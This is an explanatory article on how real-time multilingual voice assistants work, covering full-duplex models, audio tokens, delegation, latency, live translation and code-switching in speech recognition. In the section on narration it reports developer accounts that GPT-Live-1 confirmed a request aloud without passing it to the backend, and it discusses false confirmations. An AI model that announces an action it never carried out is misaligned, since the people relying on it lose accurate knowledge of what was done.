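# Real-time multilingual voice assistants: how they work, how they handle mixed languages, and how reliable they are

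## What is a real-time multilingual voice assistant?

A real-time voice assistant is a program that answers speech with speech within about a second, so a person can hold a conversation with it. People use these assistants to look things up, practise a language, order food by phone or change an appointment. A multilingual assistant does this in several languages, and some of its users switch between two languages within a call or even a sentence.

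OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features. Dictation only turns speech into a typed message, so fewer people than that hold spoken conversations. OpenAI also acknowledges that its voice model may have a foreign accent or gaps in fluency in certain languages. A "multilingual" assistant is therefore one that accepts several languages, but it may not handle them all equally well.

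### From a chain of models to one that listens while it talks

A cascaded voice assistant runs three models in sequence. A speech recognition (ASR) model turns the user's speech into text, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) writes a reply, and a speech synthesis model turns that reply into speech. The first version of ChatGPT Voice worked this way. This design lets a developer use the strongest text model available, but every step adds delay, and the transcript loses most of the speaker's tone and timing.

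Developers built speech-to-speech models to fix both problems. A single model takes in audio and produces audio, with no separate transcription step. Many of these models use audio tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a short slice of sound. A language model can process and predict these tokens like pieces of text. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4o in May 2024 as the moment when users began to expect an assistant they could interrupt.

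An assistant built on a single model can still misjudge when the user has finished speaking. Turn-based assistants wait until the user seems to have finished before they reply, and for a long time their test for this was crude. In the older systems that Lu and colleagues describe, about 300 milliseconds of silence ended the user's turn. That worked acceptably for short commands but badly for nearly everything else, because people pause mid-sentence to think. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a speech-to-speech model, also judged turns by silence, and OpenAI admits that a brief pause or background noise could make it start talking at the wrong moment.

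Full-duplex assistants can listen and speak at the same time. They replaced turn-based assistants because people talk over each other in conversation, sometimes to interrupt and sometimes to say "uh-huh", which shows they are following but don't want a turn to speak. According to *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), most speech models in November 2025 still could not listen while they spoke. ChatGPT's default voice could do this within a year.

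OpenAI presents these changes as three generations, which is fair as a history of its own products but runs two separate questions together. One is how many models handle the sound. The other is whether the system keeps listening while it talks. Yang, Fujita and Sudo (2026), in *DuplexCascade*, built a full-duplex system out of the old three-part chain, by cutting the conversation into very short exchanges and giving the text model special control tokens for managing turns. All four combinations exist:

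| | Turn-based | Full-duplex |
|---|---|---|
| Cascaded | The original ChatGPT Voice | DuplexCascade |
| Speech-to-speech | ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live |

The label "full-duplex" also needs some caution. Lu and colleagues count more than a dozen recent systems that claim it but differ substantially in what they can do. They also point out that the idea predates the current models. In 2018, Google showed a system called Duplex that phoned a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings.

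A model fast enough to hold a conversation is seldom the best one for a hard problem, so some assistants use delegation, in which the voice model sends difficult requests to a stronger backend model. The backend model reasons, searches or uses tools while the conversation continues.

In December 2026, the two best-known systems are ChatGPT Voice, which uses OpenAI's GPT-Live-1.1, and Google's Gemini 4 Live. Google says Gemini 4 Live starts speaking after 0.39 seconds, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live And Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026). Developers building their own voice agents can also choose Grok Voice 3.0, Phonic 1 or Eleven Realtime Max (Diario TI, *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*). OpenAI says GPT-Live-1.1 better understands people who alternate between languages in one conversation, but Diario TI reports that the company published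 no test results for the new version. Exame's *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques* (2026) also notes that OpenAI gave no accuracy figures for Brazilian Portuguese.

### Two languages in one conversation

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages within one conversation or sentence. Linguists first classify it by where the switch occurs. In *Themes in the study of code-switching*, Bullock and Toribio give an example of a Swahili-English speaker switching between sentences: "That's too much. Sina pesa" (I don't have much money). Each sentence is in one language, so a listener who knows both can understand each one separately.

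A mid-sentence switch, which linguists call intra-sentential code-switching, is harder to analyse because the sentence combines two grammars. The standard example is the title of a 1980 paper by the linguist Shana Poplack, "Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish y termino en español" (and I finish in Spanish). Speakers also attach short tags from one language to a sentence in the other, which requires little command of the second language. For example, a French speaker might end a French sentence with "ya know".

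Single words are hard to classify as borrowing or switching. Japanese speakers say *bēsubōru* for "baseball" without speaking English, because the word is now part of Japanese. But a bilingual may also use a foreign word that nobody around them has used before. The speaker needs to know only one word of Spanish to say "This is a good baile!" (dance party), an example from *A Survey of Code-switching* (Doğruöz, Bullock and colleagues, 2023). Poplack (2013), in *The second decade (1973–1983)*, reports that the vast majority of language mixing consists of such single items, and that nearly all of them take on the grammar of the surrounding language at once. She counts them as borrowing. Other linguists place borrowing and switching on a continuum, and Poplack concedes that 33 years of research had produced no consensus. The dispute matters in practice because a speech system could do well on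 a test full of borrowed nouns and still fail when a whole phrase changes language.

Many researchers describe the grammar of mixed sentences using the idea of a main language, or matrix language. It supplies the frame of the clause, and the other language supplies words or phrases that fit into it. The usual signs of the main language are the form of the conjugated verb and the word order, as *Adjective position in the code-switched speech of Spanish and Papiamento heritage speakers* explains. Computational work relies heavily on this model, more than linguists would like. Doğruöz and colleagues object that a main language is not always identifiable, and that different methods of finding it agree reliably only on simple insertions. The model applies to one clause at a time, so it does not cover a sentence whose first clause is English and whose second is Afrikaans.

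Bilingual speakers follow rules when they mix languages, whichever theory of those rules is right. Poplack proposes in *Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL* that fluent bilinguals tend to switch at points where the word orders of the two languages line up. Bullock and Toribio invented a sentence that changes language at nearly every word, "Sometimes yo will empezar a oración in inglés and termino in español", and say that Spanish-English bilinguals would neither produce nor accept it.

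Code-switching is ordinary, competent speech, though people often take it for a sign of poor command of one or both languages. Bullock and Toribio cite research on bilingual children in which the ability to switch within a sentence grew along with mastery of grammar. Switching also does not slow speakers down overall. Beatty-Martínez, Navarro-Torres and Dussias (2020), in *Codeswitching*, review recordings from New Mexico in which stretches of speech containing a switch were faster than comparable stretches in one language. They argue that practised bilinguals use whichever word or phrase comes to mind first, from either language, and that this makes speech easier to plan.

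People also switch languages for social reasons, to quote someone, stress a point or show that they belong to a group. Other switches fill a gap in vocabulary. *Development of intrasentential code-switching patterns in Spanish-speaking English learners* (Schneider, Morini and colleagues, 2026) studied 195 children retelling stories in each language. In kindergarten the children switched into Spanish during the English task, but by second grade they switched into English during the Spanish task. A switch is therefore weak evidence of which language a caller prefers to hear, since it may reflect habit, emphasis or a missing word.

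Language-mixing habits also differ by community. Beatty-Martínez and colleagues describe studies in which Puerto Ricans in New York mixed Spanish and English freely, while French-English bilinguals around Ottawa made their switches stand out for contrast or emphasis. Doğruöz and colleagues note that one community in southern India is fluent in both Konkani and Kannada but does not mix them at all. A linguist who studied the community attributed this to the higher prestige of Konkani.

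Even people who habitually switch languages mostly use one at a time. In a collection of bilingual conversation from Miami, only 5.8% of 42,291 utterances mixed languages. A voice assistant can therefore perform very well on average while handling mixed sentences badly. Those sentences may also contain a disproportionate share of the information. Doğruöz and colleagues cite a study of Czech-English bilinguals who, when speaking Czech, switched to English for words high in information.

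### A caller with two appointments

Suppose that a caller has two appointments at a clinic and says to its voice assistant:

> Quiero cancelar the Tuesday appointment, no la del jueves.

In English, this invented sentence means "I want to cancel the Tuesday appointment, not Thursday's." Spanish is the main language because it supplies the conjugated verb *quiero*. *Code-Switching Language Modeling using Syntax-Aware Multi-Task Learning* (2018) calls a phrase like "the Tuesday appointment" an island, meaning that it is wholly in one language and keeps that language's grammar. English puts the day before the noun, where Spanish would have *la cita del martes*. The switch falls between a verb and its object, which come in the same order in both languages.

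Other callers would divide the sentence between the two languages differently. *Structural and Extralinguistic Aspects of Code-Switching* describes research in which bilinguals in Miami more often put a Spanish article before an English noun than an English article before a Spanish noun, while bilinguals in Nicaragua more often did the opposite. An assistant tuned to one community's pattern may have to handle another's on the next call.

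The words *la* and *no* make the request harder to interpret than it looks. *La* ("the one") is feminine because it agrees with *cita*, the Spanish for "appointment", which the caller never says. The system has to connect *la* to an English noun that has no gender. The meaning of *no* depends on whether the caller pauses after it. Without a pause, *no la del jueves* means "not Thursday's". With one, it means "no, Thursday's", and the caller is correcting herself. If a cascaded system's transcript omits the pause, the system can't tell which appointment she means, even if every word is correct.

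The assistant has five things to get right:

1. The words. "Tuesday" and *jueves* matter far more than "the", although word error rate, the usual measure of transcription, counts each mistake equally.
2. The request, which is to cancel one appointment and leave the other alone.
3. The reply language. Spanish is the safer guess because it frames the sentence, but English or a mixture might suit this caller just as well. An abrupt change to a third language would suit nobody.
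4. The action: the clinic's calendar should lose Tuesday's entry and keep Thursday's.
5. The account of the action. If the assistant says *Listo, cancelé la cita del martes* ("Done, I cancelled Tuesday's appointment"), then the cancellation should have happened.

An assistant can succeed at one step and fail at the next. It can transcribe the sentence perfectly but cancel the wrong day, or cancel the right day but reply in a language the caller finds odd. A false confirmation may be the worst error for the caller, because she hangs up with no reason to check.

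### What the assistant computes, writes and says

Checking an assistant's account of itself requires distinguishing its hidden computation, its reasoning trace and its spoken narration. The hidden computation is the vast number of numerical operations inside the neural network that produce its output, and nobody can simply read reasons from them. The reasoning trace, also called chain of thought, is intermediate text that some models write before or during an answer, such as "The caller wants Tuesday cancelled and Thursday kept." Spoken narration is what the assistant says aloud about its reasoning, progress or actions, such as "One moment, I'm looking for your appointment."

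Users of a voice assistant generally hear only its narration, and when the assistant delegates a task, one model can do the reasoning while another narrates. In the code sample in OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), an application sends the conversation so far to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with an instruction to reply in two short spoken sentences. The application then passes only Codex's final response to GPT-Live-1, so the model that speaks to the user has no access to any reasoning trace Codex wrote.

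While the backend model works, the voice model can fill the time with short phrases such as "I'm checking that". Exame reports that GPT-Live-1.1 varies these phrases during a search so that users hear less repetition. This is a change of style, and the phrases are still true only if a check is under way. According to Diario TI, some developers said GPT-Live-1 had confirmed a request aloud without passing it to the backend model. These reports are second-hand and give no rate, so they show that the failure can occur but not how often.

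An assistant's description of what it did is fairly easy to check. The clinic's calendar shows whether Tuesday's appointment is still there. Its explanation of why it did something is harder to check, because a correct result does not prove that the stated reasons produced it. An assistant might say it chose Tuesday because the caller ruled out Thursday, when it had picked the first day mentioned and ignored the rest. The calendar would look the same either way. Researchers use the word faithfulness for how closely an explanation reflects what actually produced the result. They measure it by changing the input and checking whether the answer and the explanation change together.

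## How can a model listen and speak at the same time?

A full-duplex model processes a conversation in time slices, each a fraction of a second long. In each slice, it takes in the latest audio from the microphone and produces the next slice of its own audio, which may be speech or silence.

Companies publish little about how their commercial voice models listen and speak at the same time. The fullest public account comes from Kyutai, a French research lab, which released a model called Moshi in 2024 along with a technical paper. Moshi is old by the standards of the field and speaks only English, but its design is still in use. The newsletter article *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* notes that Nvidia built its PersonaPlex model on Moshi. Kyutai's newer translation models also work the same way.

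### From sound to audio tokens

A microphone supplies Moshi with 24,000 measurements of air pressure a second, far too many for a language model to predict one by one in real time. Moshi therefore uses a neural codec, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses sound into a few whole numbers, called audio tokens, and the decoder turns the tokens back into sound.

The codec that Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, describe is called Mimi. It cuts sound into frames of 80 milliseconds (ms), which makes 12.5 frames a second, and handles each frame in three steps:

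1. The encoder reduces the frame's 1,920 measurements to a list of 512 numbers that describes the sound, taking account of what came just before.
2. It looks up this description in a codebook, a learned table of 2,048 entries, and keeps the number of the closest entry. This token mostly captures which speech sounds the frame contains.
3. Seven more codebooks record the finer detail, such as the speaker's voice and the noise in the room. They work as a chain, in which each codebook records the error that the one before it left over.

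Each frame therefore becomes eight tokens, and a second of sound becomes 100 tokens. Each token is one of 2,048 entries and takes 11 bits, so the stream needs only 1,100 bits a second.

The token for speech sounds was the hardest to design. WavLM, the best existing model for recognising such sounds, uses the audio both before and after a given moment, but a live system doesn't have the later audio. Défossez and colleagues therefore used WavLM only during training, when Mimi learned to match its output from past audio alone. They also found that sound quality suffered when this token came first in the chain, so they gave it its own codebook.

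Suppose the clinic's caller takes four seconds to say *Quiero cancelar the Tuesday appointment, no la del jueves*. Mimi would turn her sentence into 50 frames containing 400 tokens in total. If she paused for half a second after *no*, the pause would fill about six of those frames. The model would therefore receive the pause, but it may still misinterpret it.

### Predicting one voice while reading another

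A hundred tokens a second is still a lot, since the same speech written as English text needs only three or four. At that rate, five minutes of audio would take 30,000 prediction steps. To handle this, Moshi divides the work between two networks. A large one runs once per frame and summarises the conversation so far. A small one uses that summary to predict the tokens inside the frame, one after another. The large network started out as a text model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and most of Moshi's knowledge comes from it.

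Moshi keeps the two voices apart, with eight tokens per frame for the user and eight for itself. A seventeenth token carries text. During a conversation the system repeats this cycle 12.5 times a second:

1. Mimi encodes the latest 80 ms from the microphone as eight user tokens.
2. The large network reads them together with Moshi's own tokens from the same frame.
3. The small network predicts a text token and then eight audio tokens for Moshi's voice.
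4. Mimi decodes those eight tokens, and the loudspeaker plays the result.

Nothing in this cycle marks whose turn it is. When Moshi is quiet, it still generates tokens, which decode into near-silence. It therefore learns its timing from the conversations in its training data, and suitable recordings are hard to get. Most of Kyutai's 7 million hours of audio had all the speakers mixed together. Software could separate them, but the separated voices never overlapped, whereas people talk over each other for 10% to 20% of speaking time. The team therefore used 2,000 hours of telephone calls recorded with each speaker on a separate channel. Equally natural timing in another language would require comparable recordings in that language.

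The microphone also picks up the assistant's own voice from the loudspeaker. To prepare Moshi for this echo, Défossez and colleagues mixed a faint copy of its speech into the user's channel during training, delayed by 100 to 500 ms.

Moshi's text stream, called the "Inner Monologue", is a transcript of the words Moshi is saying, not a reasoning trace. In each frame, the model predicts the text first and uses it to guide the sound. The team found that this greatly improved the quality of what Moshi said. About 65% of the text tokens are padding, because speech has far fewer words than frames. Moshi doesn't transcribe the user, so developers can read in its logs what it said, but not which of the user's words it recognised.

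Moshi's delay is 160 ms in theory and about 200 ms in practice. The theoretical delay includes 80 ms to collect a frame of audio. The other 80 ms comes from generating the fine acoustic detail one frame after the speech sounds, which makes Moshi's speech more stable.

Moshi reacts quickly but is not a good conversationalist. It sometimes replies too quickly, stays silent or misses the point, according to slides from Kyutai's *Moshi*. In the model's documentation, *moshiko candle q8*, Kyutai recommends it for casual conversation and simple facts, and warns that it has limited ability on complex tasks and cannot use tools, which it would need to cancel an appointment, for example.

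### Thinker and Talker

Alibaba's Qwen Omni models use separate networks to compose a reply and to speak it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a large network, the Thinker, which takes in the user's audio and writes a reply as text. A second network about a tenth of its size, the Talker, turns the reply into audio tokens, starting on the first words while the Thinker is still writing the rest. For each 80 ms frame of audio, the Talker predicts one token and a small module fills in the others. A final network converts each frame into sound as soon as its tokens are complete.

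This resembles the last two stages of a cascaded system, but the Talker receives the conversation so far and the Thinker's representation of the user's audio as well as the text, so it can match its tone to the user's. Because the text exists before the sound, a developer can put a safety filter or a database lookup between them. Moshi leaves almost no time for such a step because it produces text and sound within a frame or two of each other.

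The Thinker-Talker design shortens the wait for a reply but does not determine when the reply should begin. The Qwen Team measures delay from the arrival of the last piece of the user's audio, and an assistant built this way still needs a way to tell which piece is last.

The newest version, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), halves the rate at which the model processes general audio, to one token every 160 ms. It accepts speech in 74 languages, not counting Chinese dialects, but speaks only 29. For example, a user can speak to it in Tamil or Swahili, but it can't reply aloud in either language.

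### GPT-Live: one model talks and another works

OpenAI says GPT-Live, released in July 2026, decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. The same process produces short acknowledgements such as "mhmm". This resembles Moshi's frame-by-frame cycle with tool use added, but outsiders can't tell how closely. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* lists GPT-Live's architecture, size and latency among the details OpenAI did not disclose.

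Delegation takes five steps. Suppose the caller asks for the first free appointment that doesn't clash with her work schedule:

1. The voice model starts a delegation, which gets an identifying number.
2. The clinic's application sends the conversation so far to the backend model.
3. The backend model searches the calendar while the voice model keeps talking with the caller.
4. The application adds the result to the live conversation, labelled with the same number.
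5. The voice model works the result into what it is saying.

The numbering matters because several tasks can run at once and finish in any order. OpenAI's Codex sample follows this pattern. In ChatGPT, the backend was GPT-5.5 at launch, and users could choose how much reasoning it did. Developers can connect GPT-6 Astra, a cheaper model or another company's model.

GPT-Live does better than Advanced Voice Mode on hard questions mainly because it delegates them to GPT-5.5, which has search tools. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, GPT-Live-1 answered 75.2% of questions correctly, compared with 0.7% for Advanced Voice Mode. The design is fragile because it relies on the voice model to recognise when a request needs help. If the voice model answers "Done" without delegating, no other part of the system will do the work. According to Diario TI, developers can tell GPT-Live-1.1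 in ordinary language when to hand over a task. This makes the decision easier to steer, but the voice model still makes it.

Continuous listening also costs money when nobody is speaking. OpenAI charges developers $0.05 a minute for an active session, and in November 2026 it added a standby mode at $0.02 a minute. In standby mode, the model stops running after 5 to 60 seconds of inactivity and starts again when someone speaks. Diario TI notes that OpenAI has not said how long the model then takes to respond.

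### Where the milliseconds go

People leave very short gaps between turns. Défossez and colleagues cite a study of ten languages that found an average of 230 ms. The table below compares that average with one example of each kind of system. The figures for the two that wait for silence are based on an assumed threshold of 300 ms, which Lu and colleagues describe in older assistants.

| | Wait for silence | Time to produce a reply | Total |
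|---|---|---|---|
| Cascaded | 300 ms | 516 ms to reach text, plus speech synthesis | Over 816 ms |
| Turn-based speech-to-speech (Qwen3-Omni) | 300 ms | 234 ms in theory | 534 ms |
| Full-duplex (Moshi) | None | 200 ms in practice | 200 ms |
| Two people | None | | 230 ms on average |

The cascaded figure is low for a cascaded system. It comes from *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a tutorial that measured 516 ms from audio to text when Qwen3-Omni's Thinker served as both the speech recogniser and the language model. A chain with a separate recogniser has one more handover, and Défossez and colleagues put the typical delay of such chains in 2024 at several seconds.

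The turn-based figure is generous too. The Qwen Team's 234 ms breaks down as follows:

- 72 ms to process the last piece of the user's audio
- 88 ms for the Thinker's first piece of text
- 57 ms for the Talker's first audio token
- 14 ms for the remaining tokens in that frame
- 3 ms to turn them into sound

These are theoretical figures for a system serving one person. The total rises to 728 ms with four people at once and 1,172 ms with six. By the Qwen Team's own figures, the wait for the Thinker's first piece of text grows from 88 to 673 ms, which contradicts the team's claim that its design leaves these delays "largely unaffected" by heavy use. Model size also affects the delay. For the next generation, the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives a theoretical 235 ms for the smaller model and 435 ms for the larger one.

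In the tutorial's tests through Alibaba's cloud service, Qwen3-Omni took 702 ms on average to produce its first sound, three times the theoretical minimum. In March 2026, the fast version of the Talker was available only through that service. A hospital or bank that had to keep its audio on its own computers could run the Thinker but not the fast Talker, and the tutorial concludes that a cascaded system was the only workable choice for such organizations.

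Moshi's 200 ms differs slightly from the other totals because it is the shortest time in which a sound from the user can affect the model's output. The model may stay silent for much longer, and often should. In early tests that OpenAI reports, the language-learning company Speak found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems, because it gave them more time to think. This is a customer's result in a launch announcement, but it illustrates how a full-duplex assistant can answer quickly when a question is finished and still wait when the user pauses partway through one.

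Google's Gemini 4 Live, released on December 2, 2026, has a response delay of 0.39 seconds, down from 1.44 seconds for the previous version, Gemini 3.8 Live, according to Business Today's *Google announces Gemini 4 Live*. The new delay is still 0.16 seconds longer than the average gap between turns in human conversation, but few callers would notice the wait.

When Gemini 4 Live needs a tool, it acknowledges the request at once and finishes the work in parallel, according to Diario TI's *Gemini 4 Live responde tres veces más rápido y traduce la voz*, so the first audio may not be the answer. A caller might hear "Let me check" after 0.39 seconds and the appointment time several seconds later. Developers can set how much the model reasons before it answers. Google's best score for completing tasks comes from the highest setting, but the 0.39-second figure may come from a different one. Google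 published no independent evaluation of either figure.

### Live translation and the problem of when to start

Live translation makes the timing problem harder. An assistant answering a question can wait until the question ends, but a live translator has to start while the speaker is still mid-sentence, sometimes before it has heard the word it needs next. For example, a German caller might say *Ich habe den Termin am Dienstag nicht abgesagt* ("I didn't cancel the Tuesday appointment"). English needs "didn't cancel" straight after "I", but German leaves *nicht* and *abgesagt* until the end. The translator must either guess whether she cancelled or wait to find out and fall a whole sentence behind.

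Google's first widely released system used a fixed delay. Misiunas and Ablavatski (2025), in *Real-time speech-to-speech translation*, describe a model that translates about two seconds behind the speaker, compared with four or five seconds for older cascaded translators. They set the delay during training by shifting the correct translation later in time, so the model learned to produce each word only after hearing two more seconds of speech. A longer shift improved translations between Spanish and English but made conversation more awkward. The model's computation time adds to the two-second delay.

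Google launched this system in Google Meet and on Pixel 10 phones for English paired with Spanish, German, French, Italian and Portuguese. A fixed delay is too long when the two languages put words in a similar order and too short when an important word comes late. Misiunas and Ablavatski say that languages whose word order differs greatly from English will need a delay that adjusts during the sentence.

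Kyutai's translation model Hibiki, described in *High-Fidelity Simultaneous Speech-To-Speech Translation*, was designed with an adjustable delay. To make its training data, the researchers gave a text translation model more and more of each source sentence and noted when the next translated word became easy to predict. They treated that point as the earliest safe moment to say the word. This method produced accurate translations but choppy speech. *NaturalFlow* (2026) attributes the choppiness to this timing rule, because a model that says each word as soon as it is safe keeps stopping to wait for the next one, which tires the listener.

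Hibiki-Zero, Kyutai's 2026 successor, learns its delays by trial and error. Labiausse, Fabre and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation Without Aligned Data*, first train it to translate accurately without hurrying. They match recordings and translations sentence by sentence, and start each translated sentence at a random point in the first half of the original. The model then practises on real recordings. It produces four translations of each one, and a program scores them after every eight words of the original:

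score = 0.6 × (match between the translation so far and the reference so far) + 0.4 × (match between the finished translation and the full reference)

The "match" is BLEU, a standard measure of how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. At each point, the reference includes the whole sentence being spoken, even the part the speaker hasn't reached, so a translation that has correctly covered more of the sentence scores higher. Training makes the choices that led to higher-scoring translations more likely. Giving more weight to the finished translation makes the model slower but more accurate.

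The random early starts in the first stage were necessary. When Labiausse and colleagues began with a model that had always waited for the end of a sentence, practice reduced its lag only to about six seconds. That model never started early, so there were no early starts to reward.

The finished system translates French, Spanish, Portuguese and German into English. On short clips from the European Parliament, it lagged the speaker by an average of 2.8 to 3.1 seconds, about the same as Meta's older Seamless system. It outperformed Seamless more clearly on passages of around 45 seconds, scoring 4 to 6 BLEU points higher with a shorter lag. However, those passages were computer-generated speech, which is cleaner than a real phone call. Listeners rated its French-to-English speech 67 out of 100 for naturalness, compared with 57 for the original Hibiki and 21 for Seamless.

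Hibiki-Zero was no slower with German than with French, even though German verbs often come late in the sentence, but its translations from German scored lowest of the four languages. German word order may have reduced accuracy instead of adding delay. The German clips may also have been harder, since Seamless scored lowest on them too.

BLEU gives no special weight to a word like "not", so a translation can reverse the meaning of what a caller tells a clinic and lose only a little of its score.

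Adding a language takes much less data than building the system did. Labiausse and colleagues used 40,000 hours of speech for each of the original four languages but only 850 hours for Italian. That was enough to match Seamless in accuracy and lag on short clips. The practice stage alone cut the Italian lag from 4.5 to 3.5 seconds.

Google's Gemini 4 Live Translate, also released on December 2, 2026, covers more than 70 languages. Google says it starts translating in under two seconds, down from more than three, and is more accurate than before for pairs with very different word orders, such as English and Hindi. It also suppresses echo so that it doesn't translate its own voice when a phone is on loudspeaker. Diario TI reports that Google tested it on 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs, an average of 125 per pair. That test left out most of the languages it covers.

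How quickly a translator starts is also a poor measure of how well it keeps up. Hibiki-Zero's average lag was about three seconds on short clips but about six on longer passages.

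## How does a speech model follow a change of language inside a sentence?

Developers handle mixed languages in two main ways. One is to identify the language first, then send the audio to a recogniser that knows only that language. The other is to use a single multilingual model that produces text piece by piece, where each piece can be in any of its languages. A speech-to-speech model has no separate recogniser, so it has to work the second way.

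The clinic caller's sentence, *Quiero cancelar the Tuesday appointment, no la del jueves*, changes language twice in about four seconds. The two designs tend to make mistakes at different points in the sentence.

### Identify the language, then route the audio

Routing lets a developer use the best recogniser for each language, and a Spanish recogniser won't write Hindi by mistake. The drawback is that the system has to choose the language before it has recognised any words, and everything afterwards depends on that choice.

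Microsoft's Azure Speech service works this way. Microsoft's *Implement language identification* describes two modes. At-start identification picks one language from the first few seconds of audio and keeps it. Continuous identification can change its choice later, but not within a sentence. A support thread, *Issue with Continuous Language Identification in Azure Speech SDK for Angular Application* (2024), quotes a Microsoft example very close to the clinic call, in which the service doesn't detect the change when someone speaking mainly Spanish inserts some English words.

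Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech*. The service cuts the audio into segments, identifies a language at the start of each one and transcribes the whole segment in that language. The researchers work for Perle AI, which has deployed Arabic speech recognition for companies in the Gulf. In their experience, the most common kind of sentence in banking, healthcare and telecoms support calls there is Arabic with one or two English technical terms. They give no figures, but if they are right, routing fails on the most common kind of sentence in these calls.

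In the clinic call, the router would pick Spanish from *Quiero cancelar*. The Spanish recogniser would have to write "the Tuesday appointment" in Spanish words. It might turn "the Tuesday" into *de tus días* ("of your days"), which loses the day. If the caller pauses after "appointment", a new segment starts and the router picks a language again, but by then she has gone back to Spanish. A router that checked more often might switch to English in time for "appointment" but too late for "Tuesday".

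Azure's containers, which companies run on their own computers, are even more limited because they need one fixed language per session. *Azure Speech* (Agustinmantaras, 2025) describes a workaround for Arabic and English that runs language identification as a separate first step. Microsoft has also previewed a feature that corrects a live transcript afterwards and can detect several languages in one stream, according to thenote.app's *For the first time, real-time transcription goes multilingual*. This suits meeting notes, but the corrections may come too late for an assistant that has to reply within a second.

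### One model for every language

A unified model has a single vocabulary of word pieces that covers all its languages. At each step, it gives every piece a probability based on the audio and the text it has already written, and usually picks the most likely one. It can therefore write "the" right after *cancelar* without a separate step to switch languages.

The audio and the earlier text can favor different words, though. After an *r*, Spanish *de* sounds a lot like English "the", so if the speaker switches to English at "the", the earlier Spanish words make the model more likely to write *de*. Writing *de* then makes another Spanish word more likely, so one error can lead to several.

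The transcripts below are invented to show how different errors would affect the caller's request.

| Error | Possible transcript | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|
| English forced into Spanish | *Quiero cancelar de tus días apuntamiento, no la del jueves* | Tuesday disappears, and Thursday is the only day left |
| Late switch back to Spanish | *Quiero cancelar the Tuesday appointment, Nola they'll wave us* | Tuesday survives, but the instruction about Thursday doesn't |
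| Word lost at the boundary | *Quiero cancelar the Tuesday appointment, la del jueves* | Without *no*, Thursday's looks like a second appointment to cancel |
| Everything translated into English | *I want to cancel the Tuesday appointment, not Thursday's* | The request survives, but the evidence that she speaks Spanish doesn't |

A lost word may be the hardest of these to notice. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a test of African mixed-language speech, describes a 33-word Swahili utterance from which one recogniser dropped nearly everything in the other language. The remaining text was fluent and grammatical, so neither a person nor a text model reading it would have detected a gap. Errors also concentrate at the switch. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), an English–Yoruba test, every system did worse on the word at the switch than on the few words around it.

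Deepgram's Nova-3 is a commercial example of the unified design. Deepgram says the model follows a speaker's switches without a separate identification step, and that it trained the model on a very large amount of synthetic mixed speech and selected real recordings. Nova-3 can handle mixing among ten languages, including Spanish and English but not Arabic or Persian. However, unified models aren't always designed to keep both languages. Abdoli and colleagues quote Google as saying that the automatic setting of its Chirp 3 model transcribes in "the most prevalent language".

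The research favours the unified design, though not decisively. *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), a literature review, cites work from 2018 and 2019 in which one multilingual model could outperform a set of single-language recognisers combined with a language identifier. A unified model could also transcribe the caller's whole sentence correctly, which a router that assigns one language to each segment cannot do.

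### One label for a whole recording

Whisper, the speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, falls between the two designs. It is a single multilingual model, but it writes a language label before each transcript, and one label covers up to 30 seconds of audio. *Are you speaking my languages?* (Kim, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 2017 system whose developers put a language tag at the start of every training transcript, so that the model learned to output the tag before the words.

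This works well when people speak one language at a time. The clinic caller's sentence would be labeled Spanish or English, and either label would be wrong for part of it. In tests reported in *CoSE-E* (2026), Whisper detected one language in mixed speech and translated the rest into English, as in the last row of the table. *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens* (2025) found that without extra training, Whisper often stayed in one language after the speaker switched.

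Mixing languages can also make a model misidentify individual speech sounds. In *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026) studied models that transcribe these sounds instead of words. They focused on sounds that only one of the two languages has, such as the "th" in "think", which French lacks. One recogniser, PhoneticXeus, correctly transcribed about 65% of these sounds when it processed each part of a mixed sentence separately, but only 14% when it processed the sentence whole. Both figures are for whichever part had the worse result. It mostly replaced the sounds it got wrong with sounds from the other language, for example by writing a French *r* in the English word "right".

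Yanuka and colleagues traced these errors to an internal estimate of the language, which the model bases on the whole recording. They tested this by changing only the estimate for speech in a single language. The recognisers then got wrong 86–88% of that language's distinctive sounds that they had recognised correctly before, but far fewer of the sounds that the two languages share. A similar edit inside Whisper changed both the language label and the transcript. This is good evidence that the estimate causes the errors, although the mixed sentences in the study switched language only once.

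Other researchers have tried to replace the single label with a set, such as {Spanish, English}. Earlier systems treated each combination as its own category, so a model trained on "Japanese-English" and "Spanish-English" could not output "Japanese-Spanish". Mitsumori, Wiesner and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Spoken Language Identification as Multi-Label Set Prediction*, trained a model to list the languages one by one, so it can output combinations that were not in its training data. They compared it with a model that uses fixed pairs and with one that scores each language separately. The scoring model had an advantage because the researchers gave it the number of languages in advance.

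| | Synthetic speech, familiar pair | Synthetic speech, new pair with English | People reading aloud, familiar pair | Spanish-English conversations from Miami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | 99.6% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| List of languages | 99.7% | 28.5% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Separate scores, told to expect two | 99.6% | 87.3% | 88.1% | 26.2% |

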